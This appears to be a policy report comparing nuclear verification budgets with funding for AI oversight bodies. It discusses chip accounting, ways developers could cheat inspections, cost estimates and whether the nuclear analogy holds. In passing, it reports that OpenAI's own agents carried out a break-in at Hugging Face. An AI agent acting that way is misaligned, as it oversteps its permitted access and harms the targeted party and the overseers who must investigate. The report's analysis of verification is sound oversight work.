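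Some proposals would concentrate AI research in one place. According to Lawfare, Ian Hogarth, who chairs the UK institute, suggested an "Island" model in which a joint international laboratory would study superintelligence in a highly secure facility. Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind has backed a similar "CERN for AI", named after the European physics laboratory. States would still need a way to check that nobody was doing the same research elsewhere.

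Britain's planned Manchester Compact is the most recent proposal, and its checks would focus on AI developers. The Prime Minister's Office's *We need to draw a line in the sand* (2026) sets out its four principles. People should be able to tell when AI is going wrong and step in. Developers should be open about risks and report incidents quickly. Independent experts should be able to check how developers manage those risks. AI should serve the public and stay out of the hands of bad actors. Britain hopes for agreement on the compact during its G20 presidency, and the leaders will meet in Manchester on 27 and 28 November 2027, according to the Cabinet Office's *Manchester to host world leaders at the 2027 G20 Summit* (2026).

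Prime Minister Andy Burnham told a parliamentary committee that the experts might be "embedded within the AI labs", according to a transcript in *Today's AI debate with Andy Burnham* (Byrne, 2026). They would then have much closer access than the UK institute has now. But the announced plan includes no international inspectorate, and experts inside known companies could not find a secret data center. Byrne, a member of Parliament, also told Burnham that Anthropic had recently redacted much of an outside evaluator's published evidence about the company. So the value of embedded experts would depend partly on who decided what they could publish.

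### What the body would check

A brief by the UN's Scientific Advisory Board covers how developers train AI systems, what the systems can do and whether the developers tested their safety properly, according to CADE's *Toward trust and oversight in advanced AI*. Inspectors need something easier to count, and in *Verifying International Agreements on AI*, Baker, Kulp and colleagues (2025) propose counting the use of AI chips, because tracking other resources would be more intrusive. Electricity has many other uses, and stored data and algorithms take up much less space than chips. The researchers would check only work that takes thousands of advanced chips several months. This spares small companies and home computers, but a powerful model could be dangerous even when run on a modest number of chips.

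Owners of large data centers would declare their chips and what they used them for. The body would then check the declarations, using a framework that Baker and colleagues adapted from the IAEA's. Suppose a treaty required safety tests for every very large model. A company could break it in several ways, and each would need a different check:

| What the body must confirm | How a company could cheat | Main checks |
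|---|---|---|
| The chips did the declared work | Submit a false record of a training run | Repeat parts of the run |
| The work followed the rules | Skip a required safety test | Test the model again |
| Declared data centers did no other large-scale work | Train a second model at the same site | Power sensors and devices that read network traffic |
| No large data center or stock of chips is missing | Train at a secret site | Chip inventories, satellites and informants |

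A careful cheater would choose the method least likely to be detected. If the body had a 95% chance of spotting a false training record but only a 30% chance of finding a secret site, its chance of catching that cheater would be about 30%. Spending more on checking training records would then barely improve that chance.

Checking for undeclared work at a known site is a form of accounting:

unexplained use = chip-hours available − chip-hours declared − idle time

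A data center with 100,000 chips has 216 million chip-hours available in 90 days. If the body could measure their use to within 5%, its error could be as large as 10.8 million chip-hours, equal to 5,000 chips running for the whole period. That would count as large-scale work under Baker and colleagues' definition. Because the same percentage error covers more chip-hours at a bigger site, the body would need more accurate instruments as data centers grew.

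### How the checks would work

For the inventory, chipmakers and owners would report each chip's location from the factory until its destruction. Inspectors would choose some chips at random and ask to see them. If 5,000 chips out of 4 million had gone to a secret site, a sample of about 2,400 would have a 95% chance of including at least one. Because the sample is small, the inspections need not cost much. It would be harder to compile a complete list, particularly of chips already sold, and to give each chip an identity that nobody can copy.

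To check a training run, the body could use a cryptographic commitment, a short string of characters calculated from the company's code, data and model. The string does not reveal the files, but it would no longer match them if the company later changed them. The body would repeat a few randomly chosen stages of the run on computers it trusted and compare the results. A company might still be able to fake a record that passed this test, so researchers are working on further tests for forged data and code.

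*Verification for International AI Governance* (Harack, Trager and colleagues, 2025) suggests a neutral data center that the company and the inspectors build and guard together. The company's files and the inspectors' tests would go in, and only the results would come out. This is meant to keep the inspectors from copying the company's model and the company from seeing the tests in advance.

Two kinds of device could monitor the chips from outside. Network taps would record a sample of the data passing between chips, and sensors would measure the chips' power use or temperature. Manufacturers could also build the checks into the chips. Secure boot restricts a chip to approved system software, and confidential computing lets two parties run an agreed program on data that neither can see. The UK institute has used confidential computing in a pilot project with Anthropic and OpenMined.

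Checks built into a chip give the most complete view of its work, but they are only as trustworthy as the chip's designer and factory. They also have a poor security record. Baker and colleagues cite an Intel report that researchers found 55 weaknesses in such features from Intel and its rival AMD in 2024. Separate devices are easier to inspect and can be simpler, but they show less of what a chip is doing.

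*Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (Scher and Thiergart, 2024) concludes that many ideal verification techniques are not yet feasible, but that greater access, such as visits to data centers, can often replace them. Inspectors could look for hidden rooms while a data center was under construction, as the IAEA does at nuclear plants, and check cameras and seals for tampering. *Mapping IAEA Verification Tools to International AI Governance* (Krawec, 2026) assesses 24 of the IAEA's tools for possible use with AI. Governments that refused intrusive visits would have to wait for better devices or accept less certainty.

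People who work on AI could also reveal violations, as whistleblowers or in interviews. OpenAI listed 287 contributors to its GPT-4 model, and Google DeepMind listed 1,254 for Gemini, so a violation on that scale would be hard to keep secret. But future projects may need fewer people. In November 2026 the UK institute told Burnham that companies were already using AI to build their next models. Relying on whistleblowers and interviews, one of the cheapest methods, could therefore become less reliable as AI improves.

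Some of these checks, such as satellite monitoring, would not appear in an international budget because the states that owned the satellites would pay for them. *Verification methods for international AI agreements* (2024) groups methods by the cooperation they require, from satellites and intelligence, which need little or none, to inspections that a suspected state must approve. The paper concentrates on detecting unauthorized development, so a treaty that also limited how people used finished models would need further checks.

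### Which methods are ready

Estimates of how long the technology will take depend on how much certainty a treaty requires:

| Method | State of development |
|---|---|
| Whistleblower programs and interviews | Could start with little preparation; reliability unclear |
| Inspections and cameras | Established in nuclear verification; need states' consent |
| Existing confidential computing | Available on some leading chips; probably open to skilled attackers |
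| Network taps and power sensors | Perhaps several months to design, build and deploy the first devices; analysis methods unfinished |
| New security features inside chips | Several years before enough new chips are in use |
| Full verification of rules for data centers | Possible after about five years of serious effort |

The times come from Harack and colleagues, who estimate several months for outside devices. If the first devices are simple, this estimate is compatible with Baker and colleagues' warning that the strongest network taps would require engineers to redesign hardware around the chips. A power meter for a server rack could be ready soon, but a tap that captured all traffic between chips would take much longer.

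Harack and colleagues base their five-year estimate on demanding assumptions: that developers can spread training across many small data centers with little loss of efficiency, that algorithms may improve rapidly, and that a treaty may have to cover secret military work. A treaty that covered only the largest civilian sites could be ready sooner. But the five years count from the start of a serious effort, which had hardly begun by the summer of 2026.

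*Near-Term Verification Methods for AI Chip Exports* (2026) identifies some narrower checks that governments could introduce within about a year to enforce export controls, using existing laws, technology or institutions. A system for tracking exported chips could later become part of an international inventory, although countries subject to the controls may be unwilling to help.

Engineers are testing the harder methods on a small scale. *AI Verification is needed for the US & China to pace AI development*, by the Sheffield engineering firm Amodo, describes two projects. Amodo is fitting network taps to a rack of Nvidia chips and repeating the rack's calculations to check whether the records are accurate. Lucid Computing, a startup, is testing devices on racks in a research cluster, where a government-funded team tries to defeat them and publishes the results, including failures. These projects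 can show whether a method works on a rack, but not whether thousands of racks in a rival's data center would be equally easy to monitor.

### Published costs and current spending

The largest cost figure is for replacing millions of chips, which owners might have to do if existing security features proved too weak. Baker and colleagues calculate that 4 million chips at $30,000 each would cost $120 billion. Four million is close to an estimate of Nvidia's data center chip shipments in 2023, and $30,000 is the price of an H100, a leading chip at that time. The total illustrates the worst case for checks inside chips, and devices attached from outside could avoid most of it.

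If the body uses outside devices, Baker and colleagues expect that it might need a sensor or tap for every data center chip to get precise measurements, which would mean making and installing millions of them. One per server rack would be far cheaper but less precise. They give no price for a device. Harack and colleagues say the cost of installing network devices on a large scale is still an open question. The paper on chip exports weighed costs by judgment, without a formal model.

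The cost of using AI to examine other AI systems is better documented. *California is deciding who may verify AI* (Stan, 2026) reports that METR, an organization that evaluates AI models, used $400,000 worth of tokens to investigate the Hugging Face break-in. Tokens are the units of text by which companies charge for their models. A body that ran one such investigation a year at each of 40 data centers would spend $16 million annually on tokens alone. OpenAI, whose own agents had carried out the break-in, paid for METR's tokens with credits. An international body would need its own money for tokens, because a company under investigation could otherwise limit the inquiry by limiting the credits.

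Current spending on verification technology is tiny by comparison. Baker and colleagues list $4.1 million in 2024 grants from the Survival and Flourishing Fund for devices that could enforce rules on AI chips. They also list an expected $2 million to $10 million from Longview Philanthropy, announced in 2025, for a wider range of hardware, including hardware for verification.

Tom Milton, who runs Amodo, gives the broadest estimate in *The UK's next AI bet should be AI verification*. He estimated in August 2026 that total spending to date on technical research into verifying international AI agreements was less than £15 million ($20 million), and perhaps only £5 million to £10 million. There were fewer than a dozen projects, and fewer than three had more than five full-time staff. Milton has a reason to make the field look neglected because Amodo would benefit from more funding, but his estimate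 fits the known grants.

Government spending is harder to identify. Milton urged the UK institute to set up a verification team, which suggests that it did not have one, and argued that a £10 million project would immediately put Britain in the lead. Lucid's testers have government funding, but Amodo's article does not give the amount. Interest in verification is growing faster than known funding. More than 100 researchers and engineers attended a workshop on it in May 2026, according to *AViD Workshop 2026* (2026). In July more than 1,000 employees of AI companies asked the US government to support an international effort to develop tools for controlling the pace of AI development.

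Governments may also have become more willing to pay. Mauricio Baker's *Nuclear Arms Control Verification and Lessons for AI Treaties* (2023) judged that states would probably accept less costly verification for AI than for nuclear weapons because AI security was a fairly low priority, though this could change. Burnham's plan to put AI at the top of the G20 agenda suggests that the priority has risen in Britain. *US-China Verification of Frontier AI* (Shih, Song and colleagues, November 2026) argued that verification could widen the scope for the United States and China to cooperate on shared risks.

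### An illustrative estimate

This calculation is an illustration, not a forecast. It starts from the number of chips because the number of data centers under inspection would depend on where a treaty set its threshold. The low case is 4 million chips at an average of 100,000 per site, which gives 40 sites. The high case is 20 million chips at an average of 20,000 per site, which gives 1,000 sites. The higher chip count allows for rapid growth in sales since 2023.

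The cost per person is based on the IAEA, whose $200 million verification budget works out to about $250,000 for each of its roughly 800 safeguards staff, including analysts and technicians as well as inspectors. That figure includes travel, laboratories and equipment. The low case assumes two people per site, enough for occasional visits. The high case assumes ten, because keeping one post staffed day and night takes about five people, and others would have to analyze the data.

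The remaining prices are assumptions. Each monitoring device costs $1,000 to buy and install and lasts five years. The neutral data center has 1,000 chips in the low case and 10,000 in the high case, at $30,000 each. The building, network and security double that cost, and the total is spread over five years. Development costs £10 million a year in the low case, the size of the project Milton proposed, and £100 million a year in the high case.

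| | Low case | High case |
|---|---|---|
| Chips covered | 4 million | 20 million |
| Data centers | 40 | 1,000 |
| Staff | 80 | 10,000 |
| Monitoring devices | 80,000 (one per 50 chips) | 20 million (one per chip) |
| **Yearly cost, $ million** | | |
| Staff | 20 | 2,500 |
| Monitoring devices | 16 | 4,000 |
| Neutral data center | 12 | 120 |
| Development | 14 | 140 |
| Total | 62 | 6,760 |

The high total is about 109 times the low one, so a government cannot use the calculation to set a budget, but it is more useful for finding out which decisions matter. Changing only one assumption in the low case would raise the total from $62 million to $142 million with ten staff per site, $542 million with 1,000 sites, or $846 million with a device for every chip. The number of devices per chip also matters most in the high case, where using one for every 50 chips would reduce the total from $6.8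 billion to $2.8 billion.

Research that made a sensor on each rack nearly as informative as one on each chip could therefore save billions of dollars a year, far more than the $140 million for development in the high case. That is a good reason to fund the research before ordering devices in bulk.

A treaty could require data center owners, rather than the body, to pay for the devices, much as host countries pay to run the CTBTO's auxiliary seismic stations. A $1,000 device would add about 3% to the price of a $30,000 chip. Excluding the cost of the devices, the body's budget would be $46 million in the low case and about $2.8 billion in the high case.

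Hiring enough staff could be harder than raising the money. The high case requires more than 12 times as many people as work in IAEA safeguards, in a field where AI companies offer some specialists millions of dollars a year. If the average cost per person were twice the IAEA's, the high case would cost $2.5 billion more. The body would probably have to begin with the largest sites and add others as it trained people.

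The calculation leaves out several costs, including special investigations, satellites and any slowdown of the chips. It also assumes that outside devices work well enough for owners to keep their current chips. Replacing 20 million chips at $30,000 each would cost $600 billion, nearly 90 times the yearly total in the high case.

Placing ten of the experts Burnham described at each of five leading developers would cost much less, about $12.5 million a year at the IAEA's average cost per person, not counting computing. The experts could see far more of those companies' work than outside testers do now, but they could not tell whether another company or a government was training a model in secret.

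## The figures side by side

IAEA safeguards and the CTBTO together need about $400 million for 2026, which is 40 times the most that the US center can receive and five times the UK institute's budget. The UK ratio falls to about two and a half if one counts only the nuclear bodies' regular budgets and spreads Britain's extra £120 million over three years. Relative to industry size, the IAEA has about seven times as much money as the AI bodies, but the AI bodies have over 40 times as much for each leading developer as the IAEA has for each reactor.

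### The main table

The table marks each sum as budgeted, requested or spent. An "estimated" figure is calculated from other numbers, and the section on each body explains the calculation. Dollar amounts use July 2025 exchange rates. A blank means no usable figure is available.

| | IAEA safeguards | CTBTO | UK institute | US center | EU AI Office, enforcement |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Yearly money, $ million | 200 (budgeted, 2026) | 149 (budgeted, 2026) | 82 (budgeted, 2026–27) | Up to 10 (budgeted, fiscal 2026) | 12–17 (estimated) |
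| Money sought or promised, $ million | 60 more (requested from donors, 2026) | | 163 more (announced, no period given) | 27 in total (requested, fiscal 2027) | |
| Latest known spending, $ million | 250 (spent, 2024, all sources) | 158 (spent, 2025) | | | |
| Staff | About 800 (unofficial) | 340 | Over 100 technical; total unknown | About 20 (estimated) | 71 |
| Money per head | $250,000 | $410,000 at its own exchange rate, $440,000 at the market rate | At most $815,000 | | |
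| Main equipment | Two laboratories, cameras, seals, remote sensors | 301 installed stations and a data center | Testing software; use of public supercomputers | Help from other agencies | Contractors' tests; can demand use of companies' computers |
| Legal right of access | Yes, under agreements with states | Station data only; no inspections before the treaty is in force | None | None | Yes, with fines for refusal |
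| Source of funds | Members' dues and donations | Signatories' dues and some donations | British government | US government | EU budget |

The EU column covers only the two units that enforce the AI Act and their outside testers. Calculating spending per staff member would be circular for the EU and the US, because the estimate of 20 staff at the US center comes from its budget and the estimate of the EU's spending comes from its staff numbers.

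The countries that the IAEA inspects pay for inspections mainly through their general dues. The IAEA expects states to reimburse only about €1.5 million of safeguards costs in 2026, less than 1% of the program's budget. A state therefore saves almost nothing in fees by having fewer inspections.

Free software slightly distorts the comparison of budgets. DSIT's annual report for 2025–26 calls Inspect, the UK institute's software for testing AI models, an international reference point. Other institutes can use it for free, so part of the British budget supports their work too. The US government has likewise donated software to the CTBTO for analyzing signals from explosions and earthquakes, and the CTBTO's data center in Vienna is building its new system on it.

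### How many times larger

The IAEA needs a total of $261 million for verification in 2026, including the money it still has to raise. Together with the CTBTO's $139 million, that comes to $400 million, or 40 times the US center's $10 million. Since $10 million is a ceiling, the true ratio could be higher.

The Associated Press report carried by ABC News put the US center's funding at about an eighth of the UK institute's. That implies a British budget of roughly $80 million, a fifth of the nuclear total. The figure is probably DSIT's planned £60 million at a recent exchange rate. In October 2026, Hürriyet Daily News' *UK pledges more funding to guard against AI risks* converted £120 million to $161 million, and at that rate £60 million is $80.5 million. The AP and DSIT figures therefore agree, but they are probably not independent.

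At the market exchange rate, the CTBTO's budget is $149 million, which raises the nuclear total to $410 million and barely changes the ratios. The table below uses market rates and shows how many times larger each nuclear sum is than each AI budget. Its figure for the UK institute's new money is HM Treasury's £120 million spread over three years.

| Nuclear money | US center, $10 million (budgeted) | US center, $27 million (requested) | UK institute, $82 million (budgeted) | UK institute with new money, $136 million |
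|---|---|---|---|---|
| Both bodies with unfunded needs, $410 million | 41 | 15 | 5.0 | 3.0 |
| Both bodies, regular budgets, $349 million | 35 | 13 | 4.3 | 2.6 |
| Safeguards, regular budget, $200 million | 20 | 7 | 2.5 | 1.5 |
| CTBTO, $149 million | 15 | 6 | 1.8 | 1.1 |

The ratio of 41 is the least fair to the US center because it compares the IAEA's requested budget with the budget Congress has already approved. Comparing the two requests gives a ratio of 15, and comparing the two approved budgets gives 35. The ratio of 15 is also imperfect, because the US request is for the following year and Congress may refuse it.

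Actual spending supports the larger nuclear total. The IAEA spent $250 million from all funding sources on verification in 2024, and the CTBTO spent $158 million in 2025, for a total of $408 million. The years and accounting rules differ, but $400 million is a reasonable estimate of both what the two bodies spend on this work each year and what they request.

Even if the UK institute spread its new money over three years, its annual budget would come close to the CTBTO's. If it spent all the money in one year, which is unlikely, its budget for that year would be about $245 million. That is more than the IAEA's regular budget for safeguards, the checks on nuclear material that 180 countries fund through their dues.

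These ratios compare bodies funded by one government with bodies funded by nearly 200, so it is also useful to compare what a single government pays for each kind of work. If the United States owes a fifth of the two nuclear bodies' regular budgets, which is probably a low estimate, its share is $70 million, or seven times the most its AI center can receive. Britain's share is about 4%, or $14 million, so it budgets almost six times as much for its own AI institute as it owes for nuclear verification. The institute is still a small item for the British government, since DSIT plans to give more than twice as much, £131 million, to the National Measurement System, which maintains the country's measurement standards, in the same year.

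### Money per head

The CTBTO has about $410,000 for each of its 340 staff. The UK institute's $82 million comes to about $815,000 for each of its 100 technical staff, twice the CTBTO figure. IAEA safeguards has $250,000 per staff member from the regular budget, or about $327,000 if donors provide everything the agency wants.

The UK figure is a maximum because it leaves out the institute's non-technical staff. With 150 employees in total, the institute would have $543,000 per head. With 200, it would have about $410,000, and the gap with the CTBTO would disappear. People outside the government can't tell how much of the gap is real until the institute publishes a full headcount.

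If the gap is real, high pay explains little of it. The top salary at the UK institute, excluding senior leaders, is £145,000 ($197,000), or about $256,000 if pensions and employer taxes add 30%. The CTBTO's 2025 spending, excluding $96 million of purchases and contracts, comes to $62 million, or $182,000 per employee. So even if every technical employee at the UK institute earned the maximum, pay would account for about $74,000 of the $405,000 gap.

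Grants may explain more of the gap. If the AI Security Institute paid £15 million in grants from one year's budget, they would come to $204,000 per technical employee, or half the gap. Spread over three years, they would explain a sixth. The institute's £5 million Challenge Fund offers up to £200,000 per project, according to Government Technology's *New Challenge Fund launched for AI security research*. That is enough for at least 25 projects, whose researchers work on the institute's questions but aren't counted among its staff.

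The public supercomputers cannot explain the gap, because their cost is not in the institute's budget. Fees for using companies' models might explain it. METR's investigation of the Hugging Face break-in used $400,000 worth of tokens, and 25 investigations of that size would cost $10 million, or $100,000 per technical employee. The institute's actual spending depends on whether companies give it free access.

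Outside purchases also explain most of the difference in spending per employee between the two bodies in Vienna. Excluding contracts, the CTBTO spends $182,000 per employee, almost the same as the estimated $185,000 in pay and benefits for each person in IAEA safeguards. The match is partly luck, since some CTBTO contracts last more than a year and the IAEA's headcount is unofficial, but it fits the CTBTO's heavier reliance on contractors.

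### Dividing by the size of what each body oversees

A large industry may need more oversight than a small one, so it makes sense to divide each budget by the size of the industry. This comparison excludes the CTBTO, which monitors explosions, not an industry. The remaining budgets are $200 million for IAEA safeguards and about $106 million for the UK, US and EU bodies combined, using the midpoint of the EU estimate.

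The divisors are round figures. About 415 nuclear reactors are operating, and they generate about 2,700 terawatt-hours of electricity a year, which would sell for $189 billion at $70 per megawatt-hour. The AI divisors are based on $700 billion in 2026 capital spending by Amazon, Alphabet, Microsoft and Meta, and on an assumed five leading developers. The $100 billion for AI companies' revenue is only an example.

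| Nuclear divisor | AI divisor | IAEA safeguards | Three AI bodies | Which has more |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | None | $200 million | $106 million | Nuclear, 1.9 times |
| Electricity sales | Capital spending | $1.06 per $1,000 | $0.15 per $1,000 | Nuclear, 7 times |
| Electricity sales | Revenue of $100 billion | $1.06 per $1,000 | $1.06 per $1,000 | Equal |
| Operating reactors | Leading developers | $480,000 each | $21 million each | AI, 44 times |

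**Capital spending.** Dividing by capital spending assumes that oversight work grows with the number of data centers. That would be true of an inspectorate that monitored chips, like the one in the previous section. It is much less true of model evaluation, because testing a model takes about the same effort whether it runs in one data center or fifty.

The second row of the table also compares one industry's sales with another's investment. Investment in nuclear power is roughly $75 billion a year, and using that figure instead of sales would increase the nuclear lead from 7 times to about 18. But the four technology companies' $700 billion includes spending on warehouses and ordinary cloud servers. If $600 billion of it were unrelated to AI, the two sides would be level in that row. Counting Britain's new money, spread over three years, would reduce the nuclear lead from 7 times to just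 under 5.

Total AI revenue depends on what one includes, since Google and Microsoft sell AI as part of other products. If the total is $100 billion, the AI bodies have as much money per dollar of sales as IAEA safeguards. They would have twice as much at $50 billion and half as much at $200 billion. If electricity sold for $100 per megawatt-hour instead of $70, IAEA safeguards would have only $0.74 for every $1,000 of electricity sales.

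Revenue is a poor measure of risk in both industries. Iran has one power reactor and sells little nuclear electricity, but it is among the IAEA's most difficult cases. An AI model that a company uses only internally has no sales, but it may be more capable than anything the company sells.

Dividing the IAEA's money by all the world's reactors makes it look more thinly spread than it is, because more than half of them are in the five recognized nuclear powers, where the agency checks only selected sites. Dividing by the 160 or so reactors elsewhere gives $1.25 million each, which is still about a seventeenth of what the AI bodies have per developer. Both per-reactor figures also include money the agency spends on other sites, such as enrichment and reprocessing plants.

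A developer is a company with many models, so a single model may be a better match for a nuclear site. The UK institute had tested more than 30 models by March 2026, or about 12 a year since it opened, according to DSIT's annual report. At that rate, its 2025–26 budget of £66 million is £5.5 million ($7.5 million) per model tested. That is nearly 50 times the IAEA's budget of about $154,000 for each location under safeguards.

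Much of the institute's budget pays for research and grants, so $7.5 million is too high an estimate of the cost of testing one model. If testing took only a fifth of the budget, it would still cost $1.5 million per model, about ten times the IAEA's average per location.

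## Is nuclear verification a sound benchmark for AI oversight?

Nuclear verification budgets are a weak guide to how much governments should spend on AI oversight, because states agreed to them for a different job and experts disagree about whether AI is as dangerous as nuclear weapons. Costing each task separately gives a better starting figure, roughly $100 million a year for a body that tests models, investigates incidents and places staff at leading developers. National safety regulators have much larger budgets. The US Nuclear Regulatory Commission's is $971.5 million, and the companies and institutions it licenses pay most of it in fees.

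### The argument in three premises

The argument from nuclear budgets to AI budgets has three premises and a conclusion:

1. The IAEA and CTBTO have about enough money to verify nuclear commitments.
2. Overseeing AI is a similar task.
3. AI could do about as much harm as nuclear weapons.
4. Governments should therefore spend about as much on AI oversight as on nuclear verification.

Taken literally, this would mean almost quadrupling the combined budgets of the UK, US and EU bodies. The argument fails if any premise is badly wrong.

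Researchers often compare AI with nuclear technology, but usually to draw lessons about strategy and institutions rather than budgets. In *The Nuclear Analogy in AI Governance Research*, Hatz (2025) reviews 43 such works and defends the analogy against its critics. Hatz argues that the analogy is useful even where the two fields differ, because it helps to learn that a nuclear policy would fail for AI. But Hatz accepts that transferring a policy directly requires close similarity between the two fields. Adopting a nuclear budget as the target for AI would be a direct transfer, so Hatz's defense of the analogy does not by itself justify that target.

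### Do the nuclear bodies have enough money?

The regular budget covers about three-quarters of what the IAEA says verification requires, and member states froze it while the workload grew. The budget therefore shows what governments would agree to pay, which may be less than verification requires.

Governments have also bargained over how much checking to do. In early 1963, during talks on a nuclear test ban, the Soviet Union offered three on-site inspections a year for events that seismic data left unclear, and the United States wanted seven. Both numbers were political judgments about how much uncertainty to accept, and neither came from a technical expert, as Daley (2026) points out in *Proving the Negative*. The talks failed, and the treaty signed later that year left underground tests legal. If the two sides had settled on five inspections, a later analyst might have treated the cost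 of five as the cost of adequate verification.

Mauricio Baker's *Nuclear Arms Control Verification and Lessons for AI Treaties* describes similar bargaining over IAEA safeguards. Big uranium producers opposed checks on mining, and developing countries worried that new measures would take money from technical aid. The resulting system had a serious gap because it focused on facilities that states declared. Iraq ran a secret weapons program partly in buildings next to declared sites, and outsiders learned how close it had come to a bomb only after the 1991 Gulf War. More inspectors at the declared sites would probably not have helped much. The agency needed a mandate to search for undeclared work, and it had not been using some useful powers it already had, such as taking environmental samples.

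The best reply is that the system has worked well since then. As of Baker's 2023 review, the strongest safeguards, which include an additional protocol, had no known major failures. This suggests that the money buys effective checks where states cooperate, so governments would be unwise to spend less. The evidence is limited because nobody can count violations that remain secret, and because intelligence agencies deserve some of the credit.

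The budgets of the IAEA and CTBTO look closer to the minimum needed for nuclear work than to a comfortable sum. They would be a minimum for AI oversight only if that oversight cost at least as much as the nuclear work.

### Are the tasks alike?

Nuclear verification covers different kinds of work. In *Trust, but P(verify)*, Panda and McKeon (2026) separate the IAEA's work from arms control and complain that AI writers often switch between the two without distinguishing them. The IAEA checks that civilian programs within a state remain civilian. Under arms control treaties, states check whether other states keep to agreed limits, sometimes through intrusive visits and sometimes entirely through remote sensors, as with the test ban. The combined budget of the IAEA's safeguards and the CTBTO pays for both kinds of work. Neither is much like testing a model before release, which is the AI institutes'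 main job.

Michael Horowitz and Lauren Kahn argue more broadly against the analogy in *Nuclear Non-Proliferation Is the Wrong Framework for AI Governance* (AI Frontiers, 2025). A bomb requires plutonium or enriched uranium, which are scarce, so governments can control who gets them. The closest equivalent in AI is advanced chips, but smugglers have reportedly taken large numbers into China despite export controls, and better algorithms can reduce the number a developer needs. A finished model is software, so anyone who has the file can copy it.

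Stewart (2023), in *Why the IAEA model may not be best for regulating artificial intelligence*, also rejects the nuclear model, partly because AI is digital and hard to detect, according to Hatz's review. *From Disclosure to Self-Referential Opacity* (2026) argues that AI capabilities have no equivalent of nuclear material that inspectors can measure. An "IAEA for AI" might therefore have the agency's structure but lack the kind of measurements that support the agency's conclusions.

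Belfield (2025) gives the fullest reply in *Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI*. Belfield accepts that a trained model is intangible but points out that training one takes expensive equipment and a lot of energy. Many steps in the AI supply chain also depend on only one to three companies, whereas each nuclear-related product under international export controls has 6 to 59 manufacturers. *Toward a Global Regime for Compute Governance* (2025) likewise describes the nuclear and chemical weapons regimes as the strongest precedents for binding AI rules. Brundage thinks the analogy between nuclear material and compute is better than many people believe.

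Nuclear verification is mostly a sound benchmark for overseeing the training of AI models, but mostly not for overseeing finished models. Inspectors could keep accounts of chips and large data centers, but they could not account for every copy of a released or stolen model. Belfield's case for the comparison also depends on leading models continuing to need enormous amounts of compute. Belfield accepts that the case would be much weaker if algorithms improved greatly or developers learned to spread training across many sites.

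The IAEA can also plan its inspections around a fixed quantity, such as 8 kg of plutonium. Horowitz and Kahn argue that AI has no comparable threshold because its strategic value rises gradually with performance. Belfield would instead use the amount of compute in a training run, since governments often learn what a model can do only after training. This is practical, but better algorithms let developers build more capable models with the same compute, so regulators would have to keep revising the threshold.

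Some of these differences make AI oversight more expensive than nuclear verification, and others make it less expensive. Testers must keep replacing their tests as new models appear. But they can learn about every identical copy of a model by examining one, whereas inspectors learn little about one fuel assembly from measuring another. Software can also run a test thousands of times with little extra labor.

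Suppose a set of tests costs $2 million to design and $50,000 to run on each model, and a testing body examines 40 models a year:

| Useful life of the tests | Design, per year | Running, per year | Total | Cost per model |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Four years | $0.5 million | $2 million | $2.5 million | $62,500 |
| Six months | $4 million | $2 million | $6 million | $150,000 |

Automation that halved the running cost would save $1 million either way, which is 40% of the total if the tests last four years but only a sixth if they last six months. Automated testing will therefore save much more if AI can help design new tests as well as run them. People would still have to check the work, as the institutes found when they used a model to grade answers in their joint tests. The speed of change raises the cost of AI oversight, but not necessarily above that of nuclear verification.

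### Are the stakes alike?

In May 2023 the Center for AI Safety, a US nonprofit, published a statement that put the risk of extinction from AI "alongside other societal-scale risks such as pandemics and nuclear war". The signatories included Geoffrey Hinton and Yoshua Bengio, two of the most prominent AI scientists, and the heads of several technology companies, according to RSIS (2023). Elon Musk called AI a "significantly higher risk" than nuclear weapons, according to the Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists' *Meet the Bulletin's new editor-in-chief, Sharon Weinberger* (2024).

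*Do We Want an “IAEA for AI”?* (Wasil, 2024) notes that governments at the Bletchley Park summit in November 2023 recognized that advanced AI could cause "serious, even catastrophic harm". Their statement supports taking the risk seriously, but it does not put AI on a par with nuclear war.

Afina and Lewis thought the signatories had gone too far. Horowitz and Kahn object that AI is not a weapon, and say it is uncertain whether models help unskilled people make weapons of mass destruction. *Today's AI Threat*, from CISAC, a security research center at Stanford University, finds the comparison with a sudden nuclear attack misleadingly simple. It suggests nuclear winter as a closer parallel and warns that treating AI like a nuclear attack could revive the all-or-nothing thinking of the arms race.

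Gibbons (2026) takes a position between these views in *The Manhattan Project Mindset*. A US president can order a nuclear launch that would kill huge numbers of people within half an hour, while the head of an AI company can release a model that might eventually harm millions if other people misuse it. Gibbons still finds the analogy useful as a warning against giving one person so much responsibility. The delay before a model causes harm gives governments some time to respond, although they may be unable to recall a model that thousands of people have already downloaded.

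Even if the stakes were equal, the right budgets might not be. The value of oversight also depends on how much of the risk it can remove:

benefit of oversight = probability of catastrophe × harm × share of the risk that oversight removes

If $100 million would remove a tenth of the nuclear risk but only a hundredth of an equally large AI risk, a government with only that much to spend should put it into nuclear verification, or into AI if the shares were reversed. The 2023 statement also mentions pandemics, so the same reasoning could make pandemic prevention the benchmark and lead to a very different budget.

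Disagreement about the danger of AI is a good reason to fund model evaluation. Belfield argues that tests can replace speculation with evidence about whether a model makes biological or cyber attacks easier. People who think the danger is exaggerated should want those tests too, because the results might prove them right.

### What the totals leave out

The IAEA and CTBTO account for only part of the world's spending on nuclear oversight. National regulators license and inspect plants, and governments keep the accounts of nuclear material that the IAEA checks. The budget of the US Nuclear Regulatory Commission alone is more than twice what the IAEA and CTBTO need for verification, although it works mainly on preventing accidents and protecting plants from attack.

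Intelligence agencies also look for secret nuclear sites. According to some experts cited in Baker's 2023 report, the negotiators of the standard safeguards agreements assumed that these agencies would find such sites and report them. The agencies did not do so reliably in Iraq, but the IAEA still depends on their tips, and its budget does not include the cost of their work. An AI inspectorate without similar help would need more money of its own to search for secret data centers.

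The public budgets for AI oversight exclude companies' safety teams and most independent testers. If five leading developers each spent a hypothetical $100 million a year on safety, that would add $500 million, nearly five times the combined budgets of the UK, US and EU bodies. These teams can make models safer, but they answer to the companies whose products they test. Reactor operators' safety staff also answer to the companies they monitor, and the nuclear total excludes them too.

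A consistent comparison would count independent testers such as METR but exclude people who work for the party under inspection. It would also count national nuclear regulators' inspectors if the question were about oversight in general, but exclude most of them if it were about verifying international promises. Nobody has published enough figures to complete either comparison. The IAEA and CTBTO budgets clearly understate world spending on nuclear oversight, because the known omissions are so large.

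### Does access matter more than money?

Iran's case shows that a larger budget cannot get inspectors into a site when a government refuses. Panda and McKeon acknowledge that a lack of technology has sometimes limited nuclear verification, but they conclude that the main obstacles have been political and expect the same for AI.

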